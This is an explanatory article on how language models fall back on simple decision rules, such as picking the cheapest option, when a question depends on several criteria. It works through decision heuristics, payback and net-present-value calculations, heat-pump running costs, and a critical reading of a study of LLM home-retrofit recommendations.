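# How language models oversimplify decisions that involve several criteria

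## Criteria, decision rules and language models

Large language models sometimes use only one fact to answer a question that depends on several. In *Can AI Make Energy Retrofit Decisions?*, Shu and Zhao (2025) asked a group of models which home energy upgrade had the shortest payback period, and most picked the one that cost least to install. But the payback period is the upfront cost divided by the yearly savings, so a more expensive upgrade can have a shorter payback period if it saves enough each year.

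*Criteria* are the features on which someone compares options. The payback question has two, cost and yearly savings. A *simple rule* (psychologists say *heuristic*) is a way of deciding that uses only part of the relevant information, such as "take the cheapest". People often use such rules, mostly without harm. Whether a model is wrong to use one depends on the sort of question the user asked.

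### Formula problems and preference problems

Some questions can be answered with a formula. For example, the payback time of an energy upgrade is its cost divided by what it saves per year. People may disagree about the figures, since future energy savings are hard to estimate, but anyone using the same figures must reach the same answer about which upgrade pays back first, whatever their tastes. In such problems, leaving out a criterion is an error whenever it changes the answer, and a researcher can demonstrate the error by calculation.

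Choosing headphones is different because no formula fixes how many dollars a higher rating is worth. Suppose one pair costs $60 and has an average review of 4.1 stars, while another costs $140 and has 4.7. A student on a tight budget and a sound engineer can choose differently and both be right. In a preference problem like this one, the answer depends on how much the chooser cares about each criterion. A model that always recommends the cheapest pair is mistaken only if its user wanted something else, and it is hard to call the recommendation a mistake if the user never stated a preference.

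Even when the best choice depends on preferences, some choices are clearly mistakes. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, mention two standards that hold whatever the chooser's tastes. Preferences should be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. And nobody should pick a *dominated* option, which is worse than some other option on at least one criterion and better on none. For example, headphones that cost more and sound worse than another pair are a bad buy for both the student and the engineer.

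Many real requests mix the two kinds of problem. A homeowner who wants a quiet heat pump with a quick payback is asking for a calculation of the payback period and a judgement about the noise.

### Five rules and three cars

Psychologists have described many rules for choosing between options with several criteria. *Explaining Results of Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Erwig and Kumar, 2022) uses a choice between three cars as its running example, which is small enough to apply each rule by hand. Each criterion has a weight that shows how much an imagined buyer cares about it, and the weights add up to 1.

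| Criterion | Weight | Toyota | Honda | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.1 | $22,000 | $25,000 | $27,000 |
| Fuel efficiency (mpg) | 0.4 | 32 | 38 | 35 |
| Safety rating | 0.3 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Comfort rating | 0.2 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 9.2 |

A buyer who takes the cheapest drives home in the Toyota.

The *weighted sum* uses everything in the table. The buyer first puts each row on a common scale, because dollars and miles per gallon can't be added together. Where more is better, she divides each car's value by the highest value in the row; for price, she divides the lowest price by the car's own price. She then multiplies each scaled value by its weight and adds up the results. The BMW scores 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.95, compared with 0.89 for the Honda and 0.85 for the Toyota. The BMW wins because its safety and comfort make up for its being the most expensive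 of the three cars and only the second most efficient. A rule is *compensatory* if it lets strength on some criteria make up for weakness on others.

The ranking here depends heavily on the weights. If the weight on price rises to 0.5 and the other weights shrink in proportion, the Toyota comes first with 0.92, against 0.89 for each of its rivals.

*Tallying* leaves out the weights and counts advantages. If a car earns a point for each criterion on which it is the best of the three, the BMW has two points and the others have one each. This is still compensatory, since a point on comfort can offset a missing point on price, but the size of each advantage has no effect, so a lead of $50 would count as much as a lead of $5,000. Ties are also common. When the Honda and the BMW are compared as a pair, each wins on two criteria. In the pairwise version that Payne and colleagues programmed, a tie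 goes to whichever option wins on the last criterion compared. The BMW therefore beats the Honda if comfort comes last and loses to it if price does, even though the order has no bearing on which car is better.

*Lexicographic choice* compares options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The buyer takes the option that is best on her most important criterion and moves to the next criterion only to break a tie. Efficiency has the largest weight, so she takes the Honda, and she would do so even if the BMW cost $5,000. This is a *one-reason rule* because the first criterion that separates the options determines the choice, and the remaining criteria have no effect. A less strict variant treats near-ties as ties. If the buyer ignores differences of 3 mpg or less, the Honda and the BMW tie on efficiency, safety becomes the deciding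 criterion, and she buys the BMW.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein designed *take-the-best*, the best-known one-reason rule, for guessing facts from memory, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants (*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, 1996). A person who has heard of only one of the cities picks that one. If she knows both, she recalls yes-or-no facts about them in order of *validity*, which is how often a fact points to the larger city when it is true of only one of the two. Having a team in the top soccer league, for example, has a validity of 87%. When she reaches a fact that, as far as she knows, is true of only one city, she stops and picks that city. If she finds no such fact, she guesses.

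To adapt take-the-best to the cars, we can count at least 35 mpg as a "yes" on efficiency and a score of at least 8 as a "yes" on safety, and use the weights in place of validity. The Toyota gets a "no" on efficiency, so it loses to either rival. The Honda and the BMW both get a "yes", so the buyer moves on to safety, where only the BMW gets a "yes", and she chooses it. The strict lexicographic chooser also started with efficiency but chose a different car, because the Honda and the BMW tie on efficiency only under the coarser yes-or-no grades.

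In *elimination by aspects*, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, the buyer sets a minimum for her most important criterion, removes every option below it, and repeats this with the next criterion until one option is left. A minimum of 35 mpg removes the Toyota, and a minimum safety rating of 8 removes the Honda, leaving the BMW. A minimum of 36 mpg would leave only the Honda after the first round. The buyer may use several criteria, but the rule is not compensatory, because a car that misses one minimum is removed no matter how well it does on the other criteria.

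A single formula can approximately reproduce tallying, the weighted sum and take-the-best. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, built a system that proposes theories of human choice and tests them on people. In one of its theories, people compute a weighted sum after raising each weight to some power. A power near 0 makes the weights nearly equal, as in tallying, and a power of 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum. With a large power, people still consider every criterion, but the top one almost always decides the choice, as in take-the-best. On choices from an older experiment, this theory predicted people's behaviour with a mean squared error of 0.038, against 0.054 for the weighted sum and nearly 0.08 for take-the-best and tallying. If the car buyer raises her own weights to a power, the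 BMW scores higher until the power reaches about 4, after which the Honda does.

In preference problems, another rule can be the correct one and not just a shortcut to the weighted sum, because people may refuse to trade one criterion for another. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the case of someone in deep financial trouble who has two ways out, one of which involves killing a person. Someone in that position may feel that no amount of money makes up for the killing. Similarly, a parent may refuse any car with a safety rating below 8. She wants those cars ruled out, and a model that computed a weighted sum for her could still recommend one of them.

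*A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice* (Dubey, Sarkar and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes an intermediate rule, in which a chooser accepts a trade only if the largest gain exceeds the largest loss multiplied by a tolerance factor. With a factor of 1.5 and the scaled values from the car table, a Toyota owner would narrowly refuse to switch to the BMW, because the gain in comfort is 0.27 and 1.5 times the loss on price is 0.28. The paper explores the rule only in simulations, so it is still a proposal about how people might choose.

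### Why psychologists defend simple rules

People usually defend simple rules by saying that they save effort and often lose little accuracy. Payne and colleagues measured both. They broke each rule into elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and counted the steps. They ran ten rules on randomly generated problems with two, five or eight options and as many criteria. On their accuracy scale, the weighted sum scores 1 by definition and a random pick scores 0.

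Some simple rules came close to the weighted sum's accuracy with much less effort. Lexicographic choice reached about 90% of that accuracy with roughly 40% of the effort when a few criteria carried most of the weight. Where the weights were similar and dominated options could occur, adding up the values without weights reached 89% with about half the effort. Under a tight limit on the number of steps, a simple rule could be more accurate than the weighted sum. The weighted sum's accuracy fell to 0.2 in one setting because time ran out before the chooser had looked at all the options, whereas that of elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56 on average.

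When Payne and colleagues removed the dominated options, those that are worse all round, two simple rules that had performed reasonably did very badly. One counts wins pair by pair, and the other accepts the first option that clears every minimum. Where the criteria agree, an option that is good on one tends to be good on the others, so a chooser who ignores the others loses little. Once the dominated options are gone, each remaining option is better than every rival on some criterion and worse on another. The criteria now conflict, and what a simple rule leaves out is more likely to matter.

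Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with five methods that combine all the available information, including multiple regression, the standard statistical technique for weighting several predictors. Simulated people who knew varying amounts about Germany's 83 largest cities used each method to pick the larger city in every possible pair, based on nine yes-or-no facts. Take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time and regression 65.7%. Take-the-best looked up about 6 pieces of information per question, while the other methods always used 20.

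That result is striking, but it concerns guesses based on patchy memory of facts that are only loosely connected to the answer. Critics also dispute what it shows. *Rationality the Fast and Frugal Way*, a reply, argues that such rules succeed only because they approximate what a fully rational method would recommend. Either side's argument does little to justify the payback mistake. A payback period is the upfront cost divided by the yearly savings, so taking the savings into account requires only one division per option.

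### Prompts, examples and reasoning models

A language model produces text piece by piece. It assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces, given all the text so far, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers, and a small change of wording can also change the answer. For this reason, researchers ask a model the same question many times, or ask it many similar questions, before drawing conclusions about how it chooses.

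The *prompt* is the text the model receives before it answers. It can be just a question, but it often includes a role for the model to play, a description of the options and instructions for deciding. Shu and Zhao compare it to the initial conditions of a physical simulation, though a language model does not calculate payback from fixed equations as a simulation calculates its results.

A prompt may also contain *examples*, which are solved cases placed before the real question for the model to imitate. Someone asking about cars might first show a finished comparison in which the cheapest car isn't chosen. Examples don't change the model, and their influence ends with the conversation. *Fine-tuning* is further training on selected material, and it changes the model for every later user.

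*Step-by-step reasoning* means that the model writes out intermediate results before it answers. In the car problem, it would write down the scaled values, then the products, then the three totals. The model continues from this text, so it can use totals it has already worked out instead of having to produce the winner directly. A user can ask for this in the prompt. A *reasoning model* does it without being asked, because its developer has trained it to work through a problem at length first. The text it produces while doing so is its *reasoning trace*. Of the seven models that Shu and Zhao tested, all released between September 2024 and February 2025, only ChatGPT o3 and DeepSeek R1 gave detailed steps.

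A model's reasoning trace shows which criteria it wrote about, but is weaker evidence of which criteria determined its answer, since a model can discuss yearly savings at length and then recommend the cheapest upgrade. To find out whether savings affected the recommendation, a researcher has to change them and see whether the recommendation changes.

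## When the cheapest option pays back first and when it does not

An upgrade's payback time is its upfront cost divided by its yearly savings. Choosing the cheapest upgrade ignores the savings, but it still gives the shortest payback for some sets of upgrades, and a little algebra shows which ones.

### The condition

Call the cheaper upgrade A and the dearer one B, and suppose that both save some money. B pays back sooner when

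cost of B / savings of B < cost of A / savings of A.

Multiplying both sides by B's savings and dividing them by A's cost gives

cost of B / cost of A < savings of B / savings of A.

So B pays back sooner exactly when its yearly savings are a larger multiple of A's than its cost is. If B costs four times as much as A, it must save more than four times as much each year to pay back sooner. B can therefore save hundreds of dollars a year more than A and still take longer to pay back.

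If all the upgrades save the same amount each year, the cheapest pays back first. If savings are proportional to cost, so that every dollar spent saves 10 cents a year, all of them pay back in ten years and the cheapest is as good an answer as any. The cheapest also pays back first when returns diminish, so that doubling the cost less than doubles the savings. For example, a second layer of insulation usually saves less than the first.

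When there are fixed costs, the cheapest option can take longer to pay back than a more expensive one. Suppose scaffolding costs $1,000 however many walls a contractor insulates, and each wall costs another $1,000 and saves $200 a year. Insulating one wall costs $2,000 and pays back in 10 years, while insulating four costs $5,000, saves $800 a year and pays back in 6.25 years.

An upgrade that saves nothing never pays back, however cheap it is, and neither does one that raises the bills. But dividing price by annual savings gives a payback of minus 15 years for a $1,500 upgrade that adds $100 a year to the bills, and a program that sorts upgrades from the lowest number to the highest would put it first. *Defining the payback period for nonconventional cash flows* (Sokolov, 2025) assigns an infinite payback period to projects that never pay off, which puts them last.

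### Two menus that differ in one number

Both menus below offer three upgrades, and only A's savings differ between them.

| Upgrade | Upfront cost | Yearly savings | Payback period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in Menu 1 | $1,500 | $100 | 15 years |
| A in Menu 2 | $1,500 | $300 | 5 years |
| B in both menus | $6,000 | $800 | 7.5 years |
| C in both menus | $12,000 | $1,000 | 12 years |

In Menu 1, the cheapest upgrade, A, is the slowest to pay back. B costs four times as much as A but saves eight times as much, and C costs eight times as much but saves ten times as much. In Menu 2, B still costs four times as much as A but saves only 2.7 times as much, so A pays back first. A and B both take 7.5 years when A saves $200 a year, and A pays back sooner than B when it saves more than that.

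The rule "take the cheapest" gives A for both menus, which is correct only for Menu 2. A correct answer to Menu 2 alone doesn't show whether a model did the division or just looked for the lowest price, so researchers also test models on pairs of questions like these. The opposite rule, "take the biggest savings", gives C for both menus and is wrong each time.

### What the payback period leaves out

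The payback period uses both criteria, but it also simplifies. Dividing cost by yearly savings assumes that the savings are the same every year. If they vary, the investor has to keep a running balance and see when it stops being negative, which can happen more than once. In one of Sokolov's examples, a project costs 12 at the start, brings in 13 after a year, costs another 2 in the second year and brings in 8 in the third. The balance goes from −12 to 1, then to −1, then to 7, so the project breaks even after one year and again after three.

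Sokolov proves that the last break-even point, here three years, is the only definition of payback that meets three conditions. The definition must give the obvious answer for a project with one payment out and one payment back. A project whose balance is never lower than another's must not have a longer payback. Two projects combined must not take longer to pay back than the slower of the two.

A simple payback figure may also neglect future rises in energy prices, according to *Financial Analysis*, the US Department of Energy's advice on paying for new street lighting. If B's savings grew by 3% a year along with energy prices, B would pay back in about 6.9 years instead of 7.5.

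Payback also counts a dollar saved in seven years as equal to a dollar today, although today's dollar could earn interest. *Discounting* corrects for this. At a discount rate of 5%, a dollar received in a year is worth 1/1.05 dollars today, or about 95 cents, and a dollar received in *t* years is worth 1/1.05^*t* dollars. The *discounted payback period* is the time until the discounted savings add up to the upfront cost.

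For upgrades whose savings stay the same from year to year, discounting lengthens payback periods but never changes their order. However, at a 5% discount rate, a dollar a year forever is worth $20 today, so an upgrade with a simple payback of 20 years or more never recovers its cost after discounting, even if it lasts forever.

The most serious omission is everything that happens after the payback date. *Net present value* (NPV) counts it by adding up the discounted savings over the whole life of the upgrade and subtracting the cost. For an upgrade that costs *C* and saves *S* a year for *n* years, at a discount rate *r*,

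NPV = *S*/(1 + *r*) + *S*/(1 + *r*)² + … + *S*/(1 + *r*)^*n* − *C*.

Over 20 years at 5%, savings of $1 a year are worth $12.46 today. B's savings are therefore worth about $9,970, and subtracting the $6,000 cost leaves $3,970.

| Upgrade | Payback period | Discounted payback period | NPV over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in Menu 1 | 15 years | 28.4 years | −$254 |
| A in Menu 2 | 5 years | 5.9 years | $2,239 |
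| B | 7.5 years | 9.6 years | $3,970 |
| C | 12 years | 18.8 years | $462 |

In Menu 2, A pays back first, but B is worth about $1,730 more over 20 years, so a homeowner who can install only one and wants the most money over that period should take B. Choosing B over A means spending an extra $4,500 to save an extra $500 a year. At a 5% discount rate, B comes out ahead if both upgrades last at least 13 years. If they last 20 years, B comes out ahead at any discount rate below about 9.2%. Someone who would have to borrow at 15% should take A, because she would lose nearly $1,000 on B.

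The same reversal happens with larger sums. TAF, a climate fund in Toronto, compares two retrofits of a building. One has four measures that pay back in 3.0 years on average. The other adds nine slower measures and pays back in 4.3 years. The larger project has an NPV of $470,740, against $250,839 for the smaller one. An owner who insisted on a payback of three years or less, a limit that TAF criticises, would turn down the more valuable project. TAF does not give the discount rate or the lifetimes behind these figures, so readers can't check how far the result depends on them.

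US law applies a similar approach to the government's own buildings. *Life Cycle Costing Manual for the Federal Energy Management Program* (Kneifel and Webb, 2025) explains the rules that federal agencies must follow, unless exempt, when they evaluate energy projects. Agencies compare costs over the life of a project, up to 40 years ahead, and may bundle measures with different paybacks into one project. For example, bundling B with C would give a payback of 10 years, although C alone takes 12.

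### Why firms use payback anyway

Finance textbooks have criticised the payback period for decades, but firms still use it. *Presidential Address* (Graham, 2022) reports a survey of chief financial officers, conducted mostly in 2020, on how often their firms used various methods to choose projects. Among large firms, those with revenue above $1 billion, 64% always or almost always used payback and 77% used net present value (NPV) that often. Among small firms, 66% used payback that often and 40% used NPV. Payback had become more common among large firms since a similar survey in 2001, when 46% used it that often, though the newer sample included only 85 large firms.

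Given these percentages, at least two in five of the large firms must use both methods regularly, so payback is often a second check on a project rather than the whole decision. Small firms are more likely to use it as their main check.

The financial officers who explained why they did not rely more on NPV mentioned a need for ready cash, a lack of financial sophistication and a preference for simple decisions. Cash matters most to a firm that can't easily borrow. In Menu 2, A returns its $1,500 within five years, and the firm can then spend that money on something else. Firms also told Graham that they trusted their forecasts only about two years ahead. NPV over 20 years depends on savings far beyond that, so a firm that distrusts its forecasts has some reason to prefer a method that relies on them less.

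A formal argument also supports payback. *NPV, IRR, PI, PP, and DPP* (Sokolov, 2023) concludes that NPV is the right measure when an investor knows everything about a project, and that payback is better when the project might end early. Homeowners often face that risk because they might move. If the owner in Menu 2 sells her house after six years and the buyer pays nothing extra for the upgrade, A has saved her $1,800 for $1,500, while B has saved $4,800 for $6,000. The argument does not support the rule "take the cheapest", since the cheap upgrade in Menu 1 would have recovered only $600 of its $1,500 over the same six years.

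Some firms seem to give too much weight to the upfront cost. In the payback formula, halving the cost has the same effect as doubling the savings. Knobloch and Mercure (2016), in *The behavioural aspect of green technology investments*, similarly say that rational investors should react equally to a given percentage change in the upfront cost or in the discounted savings they expect. They cite a study by Anderson and Newell, in which manufacturers that had received advice from energy auditors were 40% more sensitive to the upfront cost than to the yearly savings. This may be a bias, but the firms may also have expected smaller savings than the auditors did, which researchers can't easily observe. Either way, the savings still influenced these firms' decisions, whereas they have no influence under a "take the cheapest" rule.

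### Replacing fossil-fuel heating with electric heating

"Always replace fossil-fuel systems with electric ones" is another simple rule for home energy. It is based only on the type of fuel. Someone may prefer to follow it to cut emissions, even if their bills rise. Whether the switch would lower their bills has to be calculated from the prices of both fuels and the efficiency of both systems.

A heat pump uses electricity to move heat into a house from the air or the ground. Its *coefficient of performance* (COP) is the heat it delivers per unit of electricity. A plain electric heater has a COP of 1. One of the upgrade packages that Shu and Zhao gave their models contains a geothermal heat pump with a rated COP of 4.0. A heat pump that draws on outdoor air has a lower COP in colder weather, so its average over a winter can be well below its mild-weather rating.

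The heat pump is cheaper to run when

COP > price of 1 kWh of electricity / cost of 1 kWh of heat from the old system.

GlobalOilShock's *Winter Heating Costs 2026-27* (2026) lists the average US prices for this winter that the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, forecast in October. The forecast for electricity is 18.23 cents per kWh. The table is based on standard figures for the energy in each fuel and the assumption that the old furnace turns 90% of that energy into heat.

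| Old fuel | Forecast price | Cost of 1 kWh of heat | COP needed to lower the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | $13.44 per thousand cubic feet | 4.9 cents | 3.7 |
| Propane | $2.52 per gallon | 10.4 cents | 1.7 |
| Heating oil | $5.26 per gallon | 14.4 cents | 1.3 |

At these prices, almost any working heat pump is cheaper to run than an oil furnace. Compared with gas, a heat pump with an average COP of 3 raises the bill by about a quarter, and one with a COP of 4 lowers it by about 7%. If the gas furnace is an older one that is only 80% efficient, a heat pump breaks even at a COP of 3.3. A homeowner who followed the rule by installing plain electric heaters would always pay more to run them than to heat with any of the three fuels.

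According to GlobalOilShock, about 61 million American homes heat mainly with gas, compared with 6.4 million with propane and 4.1 million with oil. So for most homes that burn fossil fuels, the rule lowers heating bills only if the heat pump is very efficient or electricity is cheap.

NEADA's *Winter Heating Report* (2026), from an association of state energy-assistance directors, gives last winter's average electricity prices as about 24 cents per kWh in the Northeast, 16 in the Midwest and 15 in the South. With gas at the national price, a heat pump would need a COP of 4.9 to cost less to run than a gas furnace in the Northeast, 3.3 in the Midwest and 3.0 in the South. These figures are rough because gas prices also differ by region. Even at 24 cents, a heat pump needs a COP of only 1.7 to cost less to run than oil heating. Most oil-heated homes are in the Northeast, so the rule can be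 right for a house there that uses oil and wrong for a nearby one that uses gas.

Suppose both houses need the heat that an oil furnace gets from 402 gallons, the amount EIA expects an average oil-heated home to use this winter. At national prices, that much heat costs about $2,115 from oil, $720 from gas and $890 from a heat pump with a COP of 3. The owner of the oil-heated house saves about $1,220 a winter by switching to the heat pump, so if it costs $12,000, it pays back in about ten years. Her neighbour, who switches from gas, pays $170 more each winter and never recovers the cost.

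The heat pump's ten-year payback assumes this winter's oil price. EIA's *Mixed outlook for energy expenditures this winter* (2026) puts that price 34% above last winter's, mainly because refineries around the world are producing less. At last winter's oil and electricity prices, the heat pump would save about $710 a winter and take 17 years to pay back.

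## The home retrofit study that reported the payback shortcut

The claim that language models mistake the cheapest home upgrade for the one that pays back soonest comes from one study at Michigan State University. Shu and Zhao posted a preprint on seven models in September 2025. In November, the journal *Buildings* published a revised version, *Large Language Models for Building Energy Retrofit Decision-Making* (2025), which adds a third author and drops ChatGPT o1. Without that model, the averages change slightly. For example, the share of payback answers in the top three rises from 26.1% to 28.0%.

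### Four hundred simulated homes

The homes come from ResStock, a set of 550,000 simulated homes that a US government laboratory built to represent the country's housing. The researchers took 400 of them, spread evenly across 49 states and three types of home (single-family, multi-family and mobile). Wyoming counts as much as California, and about a third of the sample are mobile homes, so the results don't show how well the models would advise a typical American household.

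ResStock gives each home's energy use, energy costs and emissions before any upgrade and after each of 16 upgrade packages. Fifteen packages contain one of five heat pumps, either alone, with air sealing and attic insulation, or with sealing, insulation and a set of electric appliances. The sixteenth is sealing and insulation with no new heating system. The researchers calculated each package's cost from a separate database, using national average prices. They then ranked the packages for each home by how much CO2 each would cut, and again by payback period.

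The models had less information. *How Well Does Generative A.I. Help With Retrofits?* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2025) quotes the question the researchers asked them. The researchers told the model that it was a retrofit specialist working on ten houses. For each house, they asked it to compare "the cost and efficiency" of the 16 packages, then name the one with the greatest CO2 reduction and the one with the shortest payback. The rest of the prompt described the packages and their costs, and gave 28 facts about each house, such as its county, floor area, window type, heating fuel and number of occupants. It did not include how much money any package would save.

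An answer counted as a top-1 match if it was the best option in the researchers' ranking, and as a top-3 or top-5 match if it was among the best three or five. Before scoring, the researchers merged the 16 packages into ten categories, because three of the five heat pumps differ only in their efficiency ratings. The scoring therefore did not penalize a model for choosing the right kind of heat pump with the wrong rating.

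### Good scores on carbon, poor scores on payback

The six models did far better on CO2 than on payback. The last column of the table shows how often a random pick would succeed if all ten categories were equally likely.

| Goal and measure | Average | Lowest | Highest | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO2, top 1 | 39.9% | 25.5% (Grok 3) | 54.5% (Gemini 2.0) | 10% |
| CO2, top 3 | 70.1% | 53.8% (Grok 3) | 86.3% (Gemini 2.0) | 30% |
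| CO2, top 5 | 79.9% | 68.5% (DeepSeek R1) | 92.8% (ChatGPT o3) | 50% |
| Payback, top 1 | 11.0% | 6.5% (Gemini 2.0) | 14.3% (DeepSeek R1) | 10% |
| Payback, top 3 | 28.0% | 15.0% (Grok 3) | 44.0% (Gemini 2.0) | 30% |
| Payback, top 5 | 34.8% | 19.5% (Grok 3) | 52.5% (Gemini 2.0) | 50% |

The comparison with chance is rough, because the models chose from 16 packages and three of the ten categories contain three packages each. A random pick would match the best category 19% of the time if it was one of those three, and 6% of the time otherwise. It would fall in the top five between 31% and 69% of the time, depending on which categories those were. The average CO2 scores exceed the higher figure in both cases, while the average payback scores are about the same as chance or worse.

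Gemini 2.0 chose the option with the quickest payback less often than any other model, but its choices were better than that top-1 score suggests. In 37.5% of homes it chose the second or third quickest, which a random pick from ten options would do 20% of the time.

Shu and Zhao explain the gap between the two goals by calling CO2 a technical problem and payback a "sociotechnical" one, with economic and behavioural trade-offs that are harder for models to weigh. But payback is calculated with a formula, so their ranking by payback doesn't require weighing any preferences.

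A more mundane explanation is that a simple rule works well for CO2. The largest package for each heat pump contains everything in the smaller ones, and extra insulation or a more efficient water heater usually cuts emissions further. Someone who assumed the largest package was always best would only have to choose among three kinds of heat pump. If that assumption held in every home, a random guess among the three would be right 33% of the time, not far below the models' average of 39.9%. The assumption won't hold everywhere, since replacing a gas appliance with an electric one can raise emissions where power plants burn a lot of coal. The researchers did not report how this rule would have scored, so it is unclear how much of the models' success on CO2 required analyzing the home.

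### Where the shortcut claim comes from

The payback scores do not show which rule the models used. The claim about the cheapest option is based on two other observations, which the researchers describe when discussing the results.

When the researchers asked models only to "identify the retrofit measure with the shortest payback period", most of them chose the option with the lowest upfront cost. After the researchers added "considering both initial investment and energy cost savings", the models discussed both criteria more consistently, but their recommendations often stayed the same.

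Neither version of the study gives numbers for this. "Most models" could mean four or five of the six, and the researchers don't say how many homes they tried or how often the recommendation changed. The unchanged recommendations are also hard to interpret without the correct answers for those homes. In some homes, the cheapest package may have paid back first, and the model would have been right to keep its answer. In others, the model may have considered the savings but estimated them badly, or it may have added a paragraph about savings that didn't influence its choice.

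The researchers also found that repeating a question could change the recommendation for the same home. They would have needed to ask both versions many times to separate the effect of the added phrase from chance.

The second observation came from reasoning traces, where some models assumed that the package with the lowest upfront cost would automatically have the shortest payback. Only ChatGPT o3 and DeepSeek R1 wrote out detailed steps, so this observation is unlikely to cover any other models.

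The same two models usually used a more elaborate method. They estimated how much energy the home used, reduced that figure for better insulation, divided by the efficiency of the new heating system, adjusted for new appliances and compared the results. ChatGPT o3 wrote Python code for some of this. However, the procedure the researchers describe has no step that converts energy into money. A model that followed it would have an upfront cost in dollars and savings in units of energy, so it would still need local energy prices to calculate the payback period. The models may have resorted to the shortcut at this point, though the study does not test this.

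The claim has become stronger in the retelling. In the preprint, models "appeared to rely on" simplified reasoning, while in the journal version they "frequently relied on" it, with no new counts to support the change. Kuehner-Hebert wrote in a trade magazine that the models considered only upfront costs and completely disregarded savings. The study supports a weaker claim, that most models chose the cheapest option under one wording of the question and one or two stated the rule outright.

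### Did the models follow the rule in the main test?

If every model had taken the cheapest package in the main test, they would all have agreed with one another. The researchers measured agreement with *kappa*, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was negative on both goals for the packages the models chose, so the researchers conclude that the models agreed less than they would have by chance.

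A negative kappa does not rule out a shared rule, because kappa can be negative even when two models almost always give the same answer. Suppose two models each recommend insulation for 95 out of 100 homes and the same heat pump for the other five, but never recommend the heat pump for the same home. They agree on 90 homes. Because both nearly always recommend insulation, chance alone would give agreement on 90.5, so kappa is −0.05.

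On payback, Gemini 2.0 chose a top-five package for 52.5% of homes and Grok 3 did so for 19.5%. Two models that choose the same package for a home are either both right or both wrong, so these two must have chosen differently in at least 33% of homes. If they read the costs in the same way, they can't both have chosen the cheapest package for every home.

At least one model may have followed a very simple rule and recommended the same package for all 400 homes. A chart in the study marks any model that did this, but the text doesn't name the model or the goal. The preprint's other results strongly suggest, but don't prove, that Grok 3 and ChatGPT o1 did it on payback. The two had identical top-3 and top-5 scores, and they were right and wrong in exactly the same homes. If they had made identical choices that varied from home to home, their kappa would have been 1, yet the researchers report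 no value near that for any pair's payback choices. If both had always named the same package, kappa would have been zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Grok 3's answers on CO2 did vary, since the researchers were able to analyse which household facts predicted them.

A model that always chose the cheapest package could give such uniform answers. At the study's prices, sealing and insulating a 100-square-metre single-storey home costs between $840 and $4,200, while a standard 10 kW heat pump costs $5,130. Sealing and insulation would be the cheapest package in many homes of that size, though a heat pump could be cheaper in a large house where insulation is expensive. But a model that favored one particular heat pump regardless of cost would also give uniform answers, and the study's text does not report which package the uniform model chose.

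The researchers could resolve this with data they already have. They know which package each model chose for each home and what every package cost, so they could count how often each model chose the cheapest one. They could also report how often the cheapest package had the shortest payback, which would show how well the rule works in these homes.

### Other reasons for the low payback scores

Even a model that used both criteria correctly could have scored badly, because it had to estimate the savings by guessing the home's current energy use, the effect of each package and local energy prices. The 28 facts covered location, construction, equipment and habits, but apparently not the household's bills or what it paid for energy.

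Small errors in these guesses can change the answer. Suppose a $5,130 heat pump would save $600 a year, and $2,500 of sealing and insulation would save $250. The heat pump would pay for itself in 8.6 years and the insulation in 10. A model that put the heat pump's savings at $450 would calculate a payback of 11.4 years and recommend the insulation. Its division would be correct, but it would make the same wrong choice as a model that ignored the savings and picked the cheaper option.

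The researchers' own ranking may also contain errors. They sorted the payback periods from lowest to highest, but they don't explain what they did with packages that raise the household's bills, as a heat pump can in a home that now burns gas. Such packages have negative payback periods, so if they were left in the list, the heat pump would rank first, and a model that sensibly avoided it would lose marks. The researchers may have dealt with this without reporting it.

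The study's cost figures also use national average prices, although installation costs vary by region, and they exclude local subsidies. A model that accounted for a generous state rebate for heat pumps might have given a homeowner better advice than the study's official answer.

To find out which household facts influenced the models, the researchers trained a *random forest*, a statistical method that combines many sets of if–then rules, to predict each model's choices from the 28 facts. County and state were among the best predictors of most models' choices and of the correct answers. A fact about how heavily the household used energy had an importance of about 2.5% but played no part in the models' written reasoning. The researchers conclude that models can identify a fact as relevant and still fail to use it. An importance of 2.5% is weak evidence for this, since 28 equally important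 facts would each get 3.6%. The analysis also can't show whether savings mattered, because the 28 facts included neither the costs nor the savings of the packages.

### The rule that electric is always better

The reasoning traces contained another simple rule, which was to always replace fossil-fuel systems with electric ones. The researchers say that models applied it without considering the trade-offs. They give no count for this rule either.

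The two rules often conflict. In a small gas-heated home, "take the cheapest" usually leads to sealing and insulation, which keeps the gas furnace. "Always go electric" rules out that package and leaves the 15 packages with heat pumps, three of which keep the old system as a backup. On payback, a model that followed the electric rule would tend to choose a more expensive package than one that followed the price rule. Both could score badly for opposite reasons, and an average score of 11% would not distinguish between them.

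The electric rule would have hurt a model's answers much less on the CO2 goal, since all but one of the packages include a heat pump and the exception leaves the heating system unchanged. This is another reason to be careful with the contrast between the two goals, because a model could apply the same crude rule to both and still look competent on CO2.

### Remedies and later studies

Shu and Zhao recommend prompts that stress the need to balance several criteria, counterexamples that discourage overgeneralisation, and step templates that make the model work out cost, savings and payback in turn. These suggestions are reasonable, but the researchers did not test the counterexamples or the templates. They describe the effect of only one change, the added phrase about investment and savings, which often did not alter the recommendation.

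The newest model in the study, ChatGPT o3, dates from April 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with models from 2026. *Catalyzing Informed Residential Energy Retrofit Decisions via Domain-Specific LLM* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that the same group fine-tuned for retrofit advice and tested on different upgrades and on discounted payback. Newer general models may well do better on the original test, but better arithmetic alone would not give them the missing savings.

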